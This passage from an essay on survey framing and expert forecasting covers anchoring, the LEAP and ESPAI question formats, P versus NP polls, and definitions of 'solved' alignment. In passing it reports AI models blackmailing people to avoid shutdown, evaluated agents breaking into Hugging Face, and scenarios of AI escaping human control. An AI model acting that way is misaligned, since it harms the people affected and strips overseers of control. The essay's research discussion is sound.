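But an answer of 28% doesn't rule out anchoring, because anchoring could have produced it. Bouchard noted that if the slow scenario had received 95%, someone could equally have argued that respondents had seen past the wording. Tereick's comparison with other questions is better evidence, but only if those questions covered the same topic and weren't influenced in the same way. Bouchard had not shown that anchoring occurred either. Tereick accepted that the question could have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

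An experiment could settle this by giving half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress. The combined share of the two slowest scenarios in that half should match the share of the slow scenario in the other half, because both cover every future in which progress is closer to slow than to moderate. If the combined share were higher, the list of options would have affected the forecasts. Fox and Clemen's results suggest it would be higher, since splitting the forecast equally among the options would give the two slowest scenarios 50% and the single slow scenario 33%.

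Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the three scenarios as a compromise between completeness and a manageable questionnaire. He said the question was not meant to capture the extreme possibilities and that LEAP would include its own tests of framing. He also agreed that the report should say the figures referred to the "best matching" scenario.

#### A vote share reported as a probability

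The other objection was that FRI had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, when the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose it. Bouchard compared this with asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. The answer should be close to 0% or 100%, even from someone who thinks the chance of an eruption is 51%.

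The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), calculated how far an expert's best-scoring answer could be from her own probability. In a simplified version of the calculation, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks that 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it otherwise. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. According to titotal, FRI scores the answers by squared error, which makes 36% her best answer, although her probability of rapid progress is 23%. If FRI scored them by absolute error, her best answer would also differ from her probability, because it would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

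The calculation also works in reverse. If an expert with the same expectations about the panel typed 23% because it was the best answer under FRI's scoring, her probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. There is no reason to think the real panelists shared these expectations, so 4% is not a better estimate of what they believed than 23%. They also may not all have answered the question on the form. It ran to three and a half pages, and one panelist admitted he had taken it to mean the chance that a scenario would get the most votes.

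FRI corrected both the report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of FRI defended the design, saying that FRI will be able to score predictions of the panel's judgement, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which other evidence supported. titotal accepted that the rest of the report might be sound, but thought FRI should have asked directly for the probability of each scenario as well as asking the scorable questions.

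The two questions in the example ask for different things, so a consistent person should give different answers, and the difference between 23% and 36% is not a framing effect. The criticism about the missing fourth scenario does concern a possible framing effect, but FRI's published answers can't be used to test for it because they came from a single version of the question.

### Evidence from experts

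Experts also show several of these effects in their own fields. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and a pair of loaded dice. The participants rolled the dice, said whether the sentence in months should be higher or lower than the total, and then chose a sentence. The average sentence was about five months after a total of 3 and about eight months after a total of 9. The experiment was small, but it shows experts anchoring on a number they had no reason to think was relevant.

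Answer options influenced the estimates of experienced mechanics. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave them a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each caused the problem. When the list left out several major causes, the mechanics moved only some of those failures to "all other problems", although all of them belonged there. Fox and Clemen found that leading decision analysts, whose work includes asking other people for probabilities, also tended towards giving each option an equal share of the probability.

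For *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked physicians about a patient in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, leaving hospital but dying within a year, living for one to ten years, or living for more than ten. The average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. The physicians were forecasting when the patient would die, and asking about each period separately inflated the total.

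The evidence is thinner for the remaining effects. Kruger and Evans studied people planning everyday jobs, and FRI's follow-up on odds covered only the public. The forecasters who judged the likelihood of an invasion of Poland were experts in forecasting, but not necessarily in Soviet foreign policy. Randomised surveys of AI researchers have shown that the answer format affects forecasts and that forecasts for HLMI and FAOL differ. The questions about particular occupations may help to explain that gap, but the surveys have not isolated anchoring, the division of the answer range or unpacking as a cause of either result.

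Fox and Clemen found that people with more knowledge of a subject are less inclined to divide probability equally among the answer options, but this may not hold for forecasts of research. Mechanics find out why a car wouldn't start, and physicians learn how long many of their patients live. Specialists in an unsolved problem have never seen how long it takes to solve, even if they know more about it than anyone else.

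## Polls about research problems and how dated forecasts turned out

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has asked his colleagues three times when somebody will resolve P versus NP, the most famous open problem in their field. Roughly, the problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most specialists think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it either way. A proof is a fairly definite goal, unlike a machine that can do "every task", so little of the disagreement about the date comes from disagreement about what would count as a resolution.

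### Three polls on P versus NP

Gasarch's *The P=?NP Poll* (2002) reported the views of 100 people, mostly theorists. Ten years later, his *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* reported 152 replies to the question "When do you think it will be resolved?" In both polls, people could answer by email in any form they liked. Gasarch's invitation to the third poll, in *P vs NP and Related Questions*, had nearly the same wording but sent readers to an online form. His *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019) reported the results from 124 people and compared all three polls.

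| Poll | Respondents | Before 2100 | Later or never | No opinion on the date | Decade of the middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 62 | 17 | 21 | 2030s |
| 2012 | 152 | 81 | 63 | 8 | 2060s or 2080s |
| 2019 | 124 | 84 | 40 | 0 | 2050s |

The last column comes from Gasarch's counts for each decade, with "never" treated as later than any date. Those counts don't quite match his totals. For 2012 they leave out about 20 of the later answers, so the middle answer could fall in either of two decades.

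Gasarch compared the shares of all respondents in his three polls who expected a resolution before 2100, which were 62%, 53% and 66%. The last figure amazed him, because he had seen little or no progress on the problem since 2012. But 21 people gave no opinion in 2002, while everyone gave one in the third poll. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares were 78%, 56% and 68%, so they were most optimistic in the first poll.

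The online form may have produced some of the extra answers. Gasarch suspects that people felt obliged to choose one of the options, even though they could leave a question blank. In the first poll, 22 people said they didn't know whether P equals NP, but nobody said so in the third. On a related question about whether randomness makes computers fundamentally more powerful, only 13 people volunteered a view in 2012, and all 13 agreed. In the third poll, 94 people answered, and about a third of them took the other side. The respondents had changed as well as the form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the form's effect. It does suggest that a form can lead people who don't know to give a date, much as people who think "never" may enter 200 years when a box seems to require a number.

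Gasarch also separated people known to have thought seriously about the problem from the other respondents. In the third poll, 55% of these experts and 69% of the others expected a resolution before 2100, and neither group was confident. The experts may know more about the obstacles, or pessimists may be more likely to study a problem this hard.

#### A year without a probability

The three polls asked for a date without specifying how likely a resolution should be by then, so respondents had to decide for themselves what the date meant. None of the polls used either of ESPAI's answer formats.

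Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, named 2050 in the first poll. In the third, he wrote that he would "always say 50 years in the future" because the event follows a Poisson distribution. He meant that as long as the problem remains unsolved, the chance of a solution in the next year stays the same. If the average wait is 50 years, there is a 50% chance of a solution within about 35 years (50 × ln 2). The most likely year is the next one, since a solution can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before. Someone with this belief could therefore answer one year, 35 years or 50 years.

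Other respondents gave more information about how likely they thought a solution was by different dates. Paul Beame pointed out in 2012 that the problem was 40 years old and said he would bet even money on a solution in the next 40, which makes 2052 his 50% date. Stephen Fenner answered "never" in 2002, but said he would bet $5,000 that the problem would still be open after five years and only $200 that it would be open after forty. Without the odds, these stakes don't give probabilities, but they suggest he was less certain than "never" implies.

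Scott Aaronson declined to give a date, writing in 2012 that his uncertainty applied to the logarithm of the number of years, so he could not choose between decades, centuries and millennia. Suppose someone spreads their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 years to 1,000. They would give a 10% chance of a solution within about 16 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within about 630. They could answer a question in either of ESPAI's formats, but a reader would learn almost nothing about their beliefs from a single year.

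### Mathematics and explanation in surveys of AI researchers

The 2023 ESPAI included a milestone about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems that includes P versus NP. Grace and colleagues show it among the few tasks whose 50% date was more than ten years away. For each task, they plot a single date that combines both answer formats.

The published answers for this milestone can be used to test the format effect on a real research problem, which is rarely possible. Each task received about 250 estimates, or about 125 in each format. With that many people, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 12 percentage points between the formats in the share who put the 50% date within a given number of years. A gap as large as the one for retail salespeople might therefore be detectable, but a small one would not.

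The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered a similar question for a fixed year. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Substantial help is easier than a solution by AI alone, so this figure is not directly comparable with ESPAI's.

#### True reasons and satisfying explanations

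ESPAI's question about "true reasons" covered typical leading AI systems in 2028. An explanation could count even if the choice it explained was wrong. The 912 respondents chose from five probability ranges.

| Answer | Range | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 5% |

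The AI Impacts results page gives 5% for "very unlikely", which must be a misprint, because the shares would then add up to only 80%. The median answer was "unlikely". If each person's probability lay in the middle of the chosen range, the average would be about 36%, well above what the median answer suggests, because a minority of people were fairly confident.

Another question in the same survey asked how likely it was that at least some leading systems in 2043 could "be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The median answer was an even chance. The earlier question was about what users of typical systems can know, while this one was about whether some systems are trustworthy. A few unusually transparent systems would be enough for the second but not the first, so the two medians can't be joined into a curve to get a 50% date of about 2043 for interpretability.

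An ESPAI milestone from 2016 allows a comparison of the two answer formats. The survey asked when AI would be able to explain a machine's moves in any computer game the machine plays well, "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers in both formats for this milestone and two in mathematics.

| Milestone in 2016 | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
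|---|---|---|
| Explain moves in games | 5, 10 and 15 | 30%, 60% and 90% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a student mathematics contest | 15, 35 and 55 | 5%, 20% and 50% |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals, and choose which to prove | 10, 50 and 90 | 5%, 20% and 40% |

For explaining moves, the fixed-probabilities group reached 50% at 10 years, while a straight line between the fixed-years group's answers reaches it at about 17. For the Putnam, the fixed-probabilities group reached 50% at 35 years and the fixed-years group at 50. For theorems, only the fixed-probabilities group had reached 50% by 50 years. All three differences are in the usual direction, with later dates from the fixed-years group, but each is based on a few dozen people at most.

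The game milestone is also a poor substitute for interpretability, since an invented explanation can feel complete to a layman. One later assessment counted the milestone as met by February 2023. In October 2023, 61% of ESPAI respondents still thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

### Dates for P versus NP that have passed

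In Gasarch's first poll, 74 people named a date for a solution to P versus NP, and the 17 who chose a year before 2020 were all wrong. Francisco Antonio Doria chose 2005, Juris Hartmanis 2012, and both Neil Immerman and László Lovász 2017. Some earlier predictions had already failed. Beame recalled a 1986 magazine article in which two prominent researchers expected a solution by 2000. Jeff Hirst remembered telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure".

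These failures are weaker evidence of general optimism than they seem, because only the early dates have had time to fail. If we treat the 2002 answers as the group's probability curve, they gave about a 22% chance of a solution before 2020 (17 of 79 answers, with the five "never" answers included in the 79). An event with a 22% chance usually doesn't happen, so the group as a whole did not forecast badly.

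*Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019) reports a bolder forecast, which the magazine *New Scientist* made in 2010. It analysed a small set of solved conjectures and estimated a 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. The problem is still open, but one miss at even odds is only weak evidence against the method. A clearer fault is that the sample left out conjectures that had stayed open, which makes the predicted dates too early.

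#### Claims and solutions

Anyone scoring such forecasts has to distinguish announced solutions from correct ones. Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of claimed solutions to P versus NP. *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020) counts 116 entries up to September 2016, of which 62 claim that P equals NP and 49 that it doesn't. Both claims can't be true, so at least 49 of the entries must be wrong.

Even careful specialists can wrongly believe they have a proof. Ron Fagin told Gasarch in 2002 that he had proved a closely related statement at least twice, and had also proved its opposite at least twice. His most recent proof lasted half an hour. The longest-lived lasted about three days and convinced "some very smart people".

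The same caution applies to proofs by AI. A system can produce a long argument faster than mathematicians can check it, so a proof may be announced well before anyone knows whether the problem is solved. The forecast for 2040 should count as fulfilled only once a formal proof checker or other mathematicians have confirmed a proof of the prize problem as stated.

### Scoring the milestones from 2016

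One unsolved problem can't show which format is more accurate. The 32 narrow milestones in the 2016 ESPAI round are more promising, because AI has reached some of them and the survey used both formats. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked how many of them AI had reached by February 2023.

ESPAI calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed in less than a year. Levermore therefore took a public success by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, as a sign that the task had been feasible a year earlier. He judged that AI had met 10 milestones and estimated from the forecasts that researchers had expected about 9. He says the judgements were partly subjective and gives a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number met.

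He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21 in one copy of his post and 0.19 in another. When he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea which tasks would be achieved sooner.

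Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers. The earliest horizon in the fixed-years format was ten years, which had not yet passed.

#### Would later dates have scored better?

One of his calculations still seems relevant to the question formats. If every date had been 1.5 times as far away, the score would have been about 0.27, which is clearly worse. In 2016, the fixed-years format made dates for high-level machine intelligence about 1.4 times as far away, so its answers for these milestones might also have scored worse.

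But the result depends partly on Levermore's decision to round each probability down to the last one the respondents had given. For example, a milestone with a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10 counted as 10% at five and a half years. After rounding, 24 milestones had a probability of 10%, seven had 50% and one had 90%. These probabilities imply about 7 successes, but he counted 10. The rounded forecasts were already too pessimistic, so moving the dates further away was bound to make them less accurate. A fair comparison needs the answers people gave in the fixed-years format.

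#### The ten-year answers

The ten-year horizon arrived in 2026, so those answers can now be checked. At ten years, the median answers in the fixed-years format imply a later date for 22 of the 32 milestones, the same date for five and an earlier date for four. For the remaining milestone, the Putnam, the answers don't show which date is later. This supports Levermore, who looked at a sample of ten milestones and disputed AI Impacts' claim that the fixed-years format consistently gives later forecasts.

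In the fixed-probabilities format, 28 of the milestones had a median 50% date within ten years. In the fixed-years format, only 16 had a median chance of at least 50% within ten years. The table lists the 12 milestones on which the formats disagreed.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to translate a language from subtitled films | 10 | 30% | No |
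| Do telephone banking as well as staff | 6 | 40% | No |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture | 8 | 25% | No |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 8.5 | 10% | No |
| Play a random computer game like a human novice | 10 | 25% | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | 40% | No |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 10 | 30% | No |
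| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 10 | 40% | Yes |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 7 | 25% | No |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% | No |
| Explain moves in games | 10 | 30% | Yes |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 10 | 20% | No |

The median ten-year probabilities for all 32 milestones add up to about 13 successes in the fixed-years format and about 18 in the fixed-probabilities format, using straight lines between the points people gave for the latter. If 16 or more milestones are met within the ten years, the fixed-probabilities format will have come closer, and if 15 or fewer are met, the fixed-years format will have.

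If Levermore's judgements were right, the tally is at least 10, because a task that was feasible in 2023 is still feasible. Reaching 16 would take six more, which would not be surprising, because several of the remaining tasks, such as writing essays and telephone banking, rely on the language skills that he thought had improved faster than researchers predicted. Someone still has to check each task against its exact wording. If they follow Levermore's rule and allow an extra year for a laboratory to carry out a feasible task, they will not have all the evidence until 2027.

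How the milestones are judged may also matter more than the format. The two formats' expected tallies differ by only five milestones, while Levermore's 90% interval for 2023 spanned eight, so two reasonable judges could disagree by enough to change which format looks better.

AI researchers do not always agree with such judges about what AI can already do. A commenter on an online copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* complained that respondents to the next ESPAI round put some milestones five years away, although ChatGPT reached them within months. The commenter thought at least one had already been reached when that survey appeared. If so, some of the error came from respondents not knowing what AI could already do, and framing the questions about the future differently would not have removed it.

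### Fast progress and slow progress

If the tally does favour the fixed-probabilities format, the reason could be that naming a probability helps people think more clearly about the future. Or AI may have advanced faster than most researchers expected, in which case any change to the survey that made dates earlier would have improved the score.

For P versus NP, by contrast, every predicted date that has passed was too early, so a question format that led people to give later dates would have looked more accurate over the past two decades. In neither case would this apparent accuracy show that the format helped anyone judge how hard the problem was.

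Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than forecast on the 2016 milestones for writing and coding but more slowly on those for playing games and robotics. The fixed-years format might therefore prove more accurate for running and Go, and the fixed-probabilities format for essays, even though all the answers came from the same survey.

More recent forecasts also miss in different directions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question about the longest tasks, measured by how long they take people, that AI can complete 80% of the time. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

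Progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was slower than forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a predicted rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and a best actual score of 74.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate. An evaluation of answer formats could give different results depending on which of these subjects it used.

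The 32 milestones provide less evidence about a survey format than 32 independent ones would, because one advance can decide several of them. Better language models, for example, help with essays, telephone banking, answering questions and explaining moves. If forecasting errors on the milestones have an average correlation of 0.2, their average is only as informative as the average of about four independent errors, since 32 ÷ (1 + 31 × 0.2) is about 4.4. A run of successes in language tasks would then be closer to one surprise about language models than to a dozen separate tests of a survey format.

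In alignment research, AI systems that do research might speed up interpretability as they have sped up coding, or interpretability's central questions might stay open for decades, like P versus NP. A question format that scored well on the 2016 milestones because it gave early dates would help if progress is fast but mislead if it is slow.

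## What counts as solved

A correct proof would settle whether P versus NP had been resolved, but researchers have not agreed on what would settle the same question for interpretability, scalable oversight or alignment. Ines, the invented interpretability researcher, estimated that the central problem of her field would be solved in 20 years, although the survey didn't define that problem. She had to choose a meaning herself, and a colleague with the same view of the field could have chosen another and answered 5 years or 60.

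In ESPAI, asking about "every task" and "every occupation" produced dates decades apart, and goals in AI safety are even more open to interpretation. ESPAI has not randomly assigned different wordings of these goals, so we can only infer how much each wording would change the dates. The questions in the table are invented, but their goals resemble ones that researchers and companies have stated in recent years.

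| Field | "When will it be true that ..." | What would satisfy the question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | researchers can explain why a particular model gave a particular answer? | Somebody traces the steps inside the model, alters one, and sees the answer change as predicted |
| Interpretability | tools can detect most serious faults in the best models? | The tools find at least 80% of the faults that a separate team has planted, with few false alarms |
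| Interpretability | researchers can explain any choice that any leading model makes? | A correct account of whichever choice a critic picks |
| Scalable oversight | a method reaches a stated score on a named benchmark? | The score |
| Scalable oversight | people can reliably supervise AI systems that do the work better than they can? | Supervisors catch nearly all serious errors, even in work with no known right answer |
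| Alignment | one company's current model almost never seriously departs from what its developers intend? | Fewer than a stated number of violations in a year of ordinary use |
| Alignment | somebody can safely use a superintelligent AI for most of what it can do? | The AI exists, does the work when asked, and AI systems have not escaped human control |
| Alignment | every later AI system will reliably do what people intend? | No failure at any time in the future |

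### Interpretability and the date that changed its meaning

Researchers can already explain some single answers, so a survey question about when they will explain one behaviour of one model would concern something they have already done. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Amodei, describes how researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he heads, traced a model's answer to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the model, a feature representing "Dallas" activated one for "Texas", which together with "capital" activated "Austin". The researchers had found only a small number of such circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

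Amodei's essay sets later dates for harder goals. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (by 2030 to 2035), interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

Amodei's two dates could differ without any framing effect, because diagnosing very advanced AI, his goal for 2035, is probably harder than finding most problems in the models of 2027. The 2027 date was also a company's target, and people often set targets earlier than the year they think likely. A strong bet on 2035 implies a chance well above 50% by then, so his 50% date for the harder goal should be earlier than 2035.

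The meaning of a forecast date can also change when someone else cites it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei for a projection by "AI companies" that it could take 5 to 10 years to "reliably understand model internals". Amodei's forecast was about diagnosis, which requires less understanding. A doctor can find a tumour on a brain scan without knowing how the brain produces thought.

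Explaining any choice made by any model looks much further away. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small one may contain a billion concepts, which would put the share found at about 3% or less. A respondent could still consistently date this goal no later than the detection of most faults, because researchers might be able to explain every choice put to them and yet miss a model that lies only in circumstances nobody thinks to examine.

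Some researchers would accept less than either. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues for using interpretability as one safeguard among several rather than treating it as the one sure way to detect deception. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of safety goals the company has completed or changed, includes a similar aim, for interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". In October 2026 the company reported that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included evidence from interpretability. If Ines had this modest goal in mind, she might answer that her field had already reached it.

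### Oversight with and without an answer key

Researchers often measure scalable oversight by the performance gap recovered (PGR). Suppose a model trained on a weak supervisor's judgements gets 60% of a test right, while the same model trained on correct answers gets 90%. If a new oversight method raises the first score to 81%, it has recovered 21 of the 30 missing points, for a PGR of 0.7. A survey could ask when a method will reach a PGR of 0.9 on a named test, and anyone could check the result.

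PGR can only be calculated when the correct answers are known, but people most need help with supervision on tasks where nobody knows them. In *Alignment is not solved*, an alignment researcher at Anthropic counts scalable oversight among the areas where PGR makes progress measurable, but reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" after working on them for a good part of 2025. A fuzzy task, such as deciding which research idea deserves a year of work, has no clear right answer.

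A respondent could therefore expect a PGR of 0.9 next year and reliable supervision of more capable systems in 40 years. The 39-year gap would be the respondent's forecast of how long it takes to get from tasks with an answer key to tasks without one. The gap would be a problem only if a report published one of the dates under the heading "scalable oversight solved".

### One generation of models or all of them

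Dates for alignment could vary even more. According to *Alignment is not solved*, harmful behaviour by models acting on their own, such as blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, fell to "essentially 0" in Anthropic's models from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Anthropic's main overall measure of alignment is an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. The author considers this the best measure available but "very imperfect", and says that aligning systems whose actions people can no longer understand is an unsolved problem. Someone who accepted all of this could answer "2025" if asked about one behaviour in one generation of models and "not for decades" if asked about superintelligence.

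Even a goal for one company's models involves several choices. Anthropic's long-term goal is for serious violations of Claude's Constitution, its public description of how its Claude models should behave, to be "rare or require explicit jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The goal covers only released models in real-world use and only violations that Claude itself could detect. A more capable Claude would detect more violations, so the standard would rise even if the wording stayed the same. "Rare" is also ambiguous, because one violation per million conversations would mean ten a day for a model that has ten million conversations a day.

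The restriction to released models also affects what counts as solved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a "misalignment incident". If OpenAI had the same goal as Anthropic, the incident would not count as a failure to meet that goal, because it happened in a test.

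In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith defines what it means to solve the problem for superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at almost any cognitive task. Somebody has solved it if they have built superintelligent agents, can safely get them to use their main beneficial abilities, and have access to the main benefits of such AI, all without a "loss of control", in which AI systems that defy their developers become the dominant actors on the planet. In Carlsmith's terms, humanity has "avoided" the problem if nobody builds such agents, and has "handled" it if somebody builds them but can safely use them only for limited purposes, such as mathematics.

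This definition would strongly affect the dates that respondents give. Nobody can solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense before superintelligent agents exist, so a respondent who expects them in 2050 can't give an earlier date, however easy she thinks alignment is. A respondent who expects governments to ban them permanently has to answer "never", even if he is optimistic about the outcome. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand for a halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". On Carlsmith's definition, such a halt could never end, because solving the problem would require the systems that the halt forbids. The institute must have a different event in mind, such as experts coming to trust a method before anyone builds the AI.

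Carlsmith also lists stricter standards that he doesn't require, including knowing how to build even the most powerful possible AI safely, keeping up with reckless competitors while doing so, and being secure against loss of control forever. He thinks it is a mistake to aim for permanent solutions now, since safe superintelligent AI could help people with whatever comes next. Respondents who imagine one of his stricter standards should give later dates than those who share his definition. If the survey question is only about "solving alignment", researchers can't tell which standard each respondent used.

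### Why the whole can take longer than its parts

Surveys can make a goal more definite by listing its parts, but respondents should often give a much later date for the whole list than for any item on it. Suppose a respondent gives each of five parts a 50% chance of being solved within 10 years, and thinks the chance of solving a part that is still unsolved is the same every year. The chance of solving one part within t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/10), which is 75% after 20 years.

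If the parts are independent, the chance of solving all five within t years is (1 − 2^(−t/10))^5. That is 3% after 10 years and 24% after 20. It reaches 50% after about 29.5 years, when the chance of having solved any single part is 0.5^(1/5), or about 87%.

| Goal | 50% date if the parts are independent | 50% date if all are solved together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five parts | 2 years | 10 years |
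| At least four of the five | 17 years | 10 years |
| All five | 29.5 years | 10 years |

The respondent's answers of 10 years for a part and 29.5 years for the whole are consistent. Correct reasoning can produce a later date for the whole, so finding one in a survey is not enough to show a framing effect.

The exact figure depends on the shape of the curves. Ines's curve rises slowly at first because she thinks a solution in the next few years is unlikely. If each part had a curve of that shape and a 50% chance of being solved within ten years, the chance that all five were solved would reach 50% after about 21 years.

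The right-hand column of the table applies if a single advance would solve everything, and some plans for alignment come close to assuming this. In 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a human one and then use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders. *Alignment is not solved* also proposes building an AI researcher that people can trust to do this work. Someone who believes in such a plan should give similar dates for all the parts and a date for the whole that is not much later.

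A comment below the post warns that, with this approach, closely related AI systems would tend to make the same mistakes, and there might be no independent group of researchers to notice them. All five parts could then appear solved in the same year but turn out to be unsolved.

The parts of a problem are rarely equally hard. If four parts each had a 50% chance of being solved within 5 years and the fifth had a 50% chance within 40, the 50% date for solving all five would be about 41 years away, determined almost entirely by the hardest part. A list of parts can also include one that never needs solving. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* puts a 1–5% chance, down from an earlier 5–10%, on a threat in which training an AI purely to make predictions produces an agent with aims of its own. A survey that required a solution to a threat like this might get a later date than researchers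 would give for making AI safe.

These calculations also limit how late a consistent answer can be. With the constant yearly chances above, and as long as progress on one part doesn't make another harder, the date for solving all five must be 10 to 29.5 years away. A respondent who answers 60 years may think the list is incomplete or that the parts will be hard to combine. If she was told that only solving the five parts counts, those explanations don't apply, and framing becomes a more likely explanation.

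### Changes of goal and changes of framing

If one group estimates when interpretability will be solved and another estimates when five listed problems in interpretability will be solved, their answers could differ because the groups had different goals in mind. To isolate framing, both groups would have to read that interpretability counts as solved once researchers have solved the five problems. One group would then estimate a date for interpretability right away, and the other would first estimate a date for each problem. Since both groups would be dating the same event, a difference beyond chance would be a framing effect.

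If research problems work like the everyday jobs in the unpacking experiments, the group that dated the parts would probably give a later date for the whole. Mentioning hard sub-problems first, without asking for their dates, could have the same effect. For example, a survey might ask respondents to think about how to tell whether a model is lying, or how to check work that nobody understands, and then ask when researchers will solve alignment. If the definition of "solved" stayed the same, the shift to a later date would be a framing effect, but the later date might be the better forecast if most people overlook these obstacles.

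A safety method could also be feasible for years before every company used it, for example if it made AI safe but tripled the cost of training. Carlsmith calls the extra cost of safety the "alignment tax". His definition requires only one actor to succeed, and he accepts that this success might come too late to stop somebody else from causing a loss of control. If a question doesn't specify feasibility or adoption, some respondents may estimate when the first laboratory could use a method and others when the last will use it, and analysts will average the two.

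"All" and "90%" also describe different goals. If ten independent parts each have a 50% chance of being solved within ten years, it would take 39 years to reach a 50% chance of solving all ten, but about 26 to reach the same chance of solving at least nine. The last part adds 13 years because it is still as hard as it was at the start when the other nine are finished. Anthropic (2026) seems to allow for this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists security improvements and aims to achieve "a strong majority of them" by July 2027, so it can meet the target even if one item is unfinished.

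For safety goals, it also matters which 10% is missing. If a survey listed ten kinds of fault, including deception, tools that found the other nine but missed every deception would meet a 90% standard, yet few people would call interpretability solved. A 90% standard based on the number of harmful incidents would lead to yet another date.

#### A survey that replaced "all" with "90%"

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the year by which artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be 50% likely. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and borrowed ESPAI's instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. The median of the 59 public answers was 2033. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, the 50% date for full automation of labor, which covers every occupation, was 2098.

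Different people answered the two questions, so the change from "all" to "90%" may not explain the whole 65-year difference. The summit was for leaders in AI safety and related fields, and someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away has less reason to devote a career to its dangers. Even the latest answer at the summit was 2045, more than 50 years before ESPAI's date.

The surveys differed in other ways that could have brought the summit's date forward. The summit's attendees all answered in the fixed-probabilities format, which has usually produced earlier dates, and they did not have to forecast particular occupations first. The summit's definition of AGI refers to the roles that existed in 2025, so new kinds of work can't delay the date at which it is met. The organisers reported the median of individual answers, while ESPAI's date comes from averaged curves.

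Comments from the summit give a small clue about how much wording affects answers within this group. Several respondents said that including physical work had made their dates later, and one would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. Although this is one person's guess about a different change of wording, it suggests that making the goal easier is unlikely to move such early dates by decades. Only a survey that randomly gave "all" to half of one group and "90%" to the other half could show how much of the 65 years the wording explains.

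### Goals without a finish line

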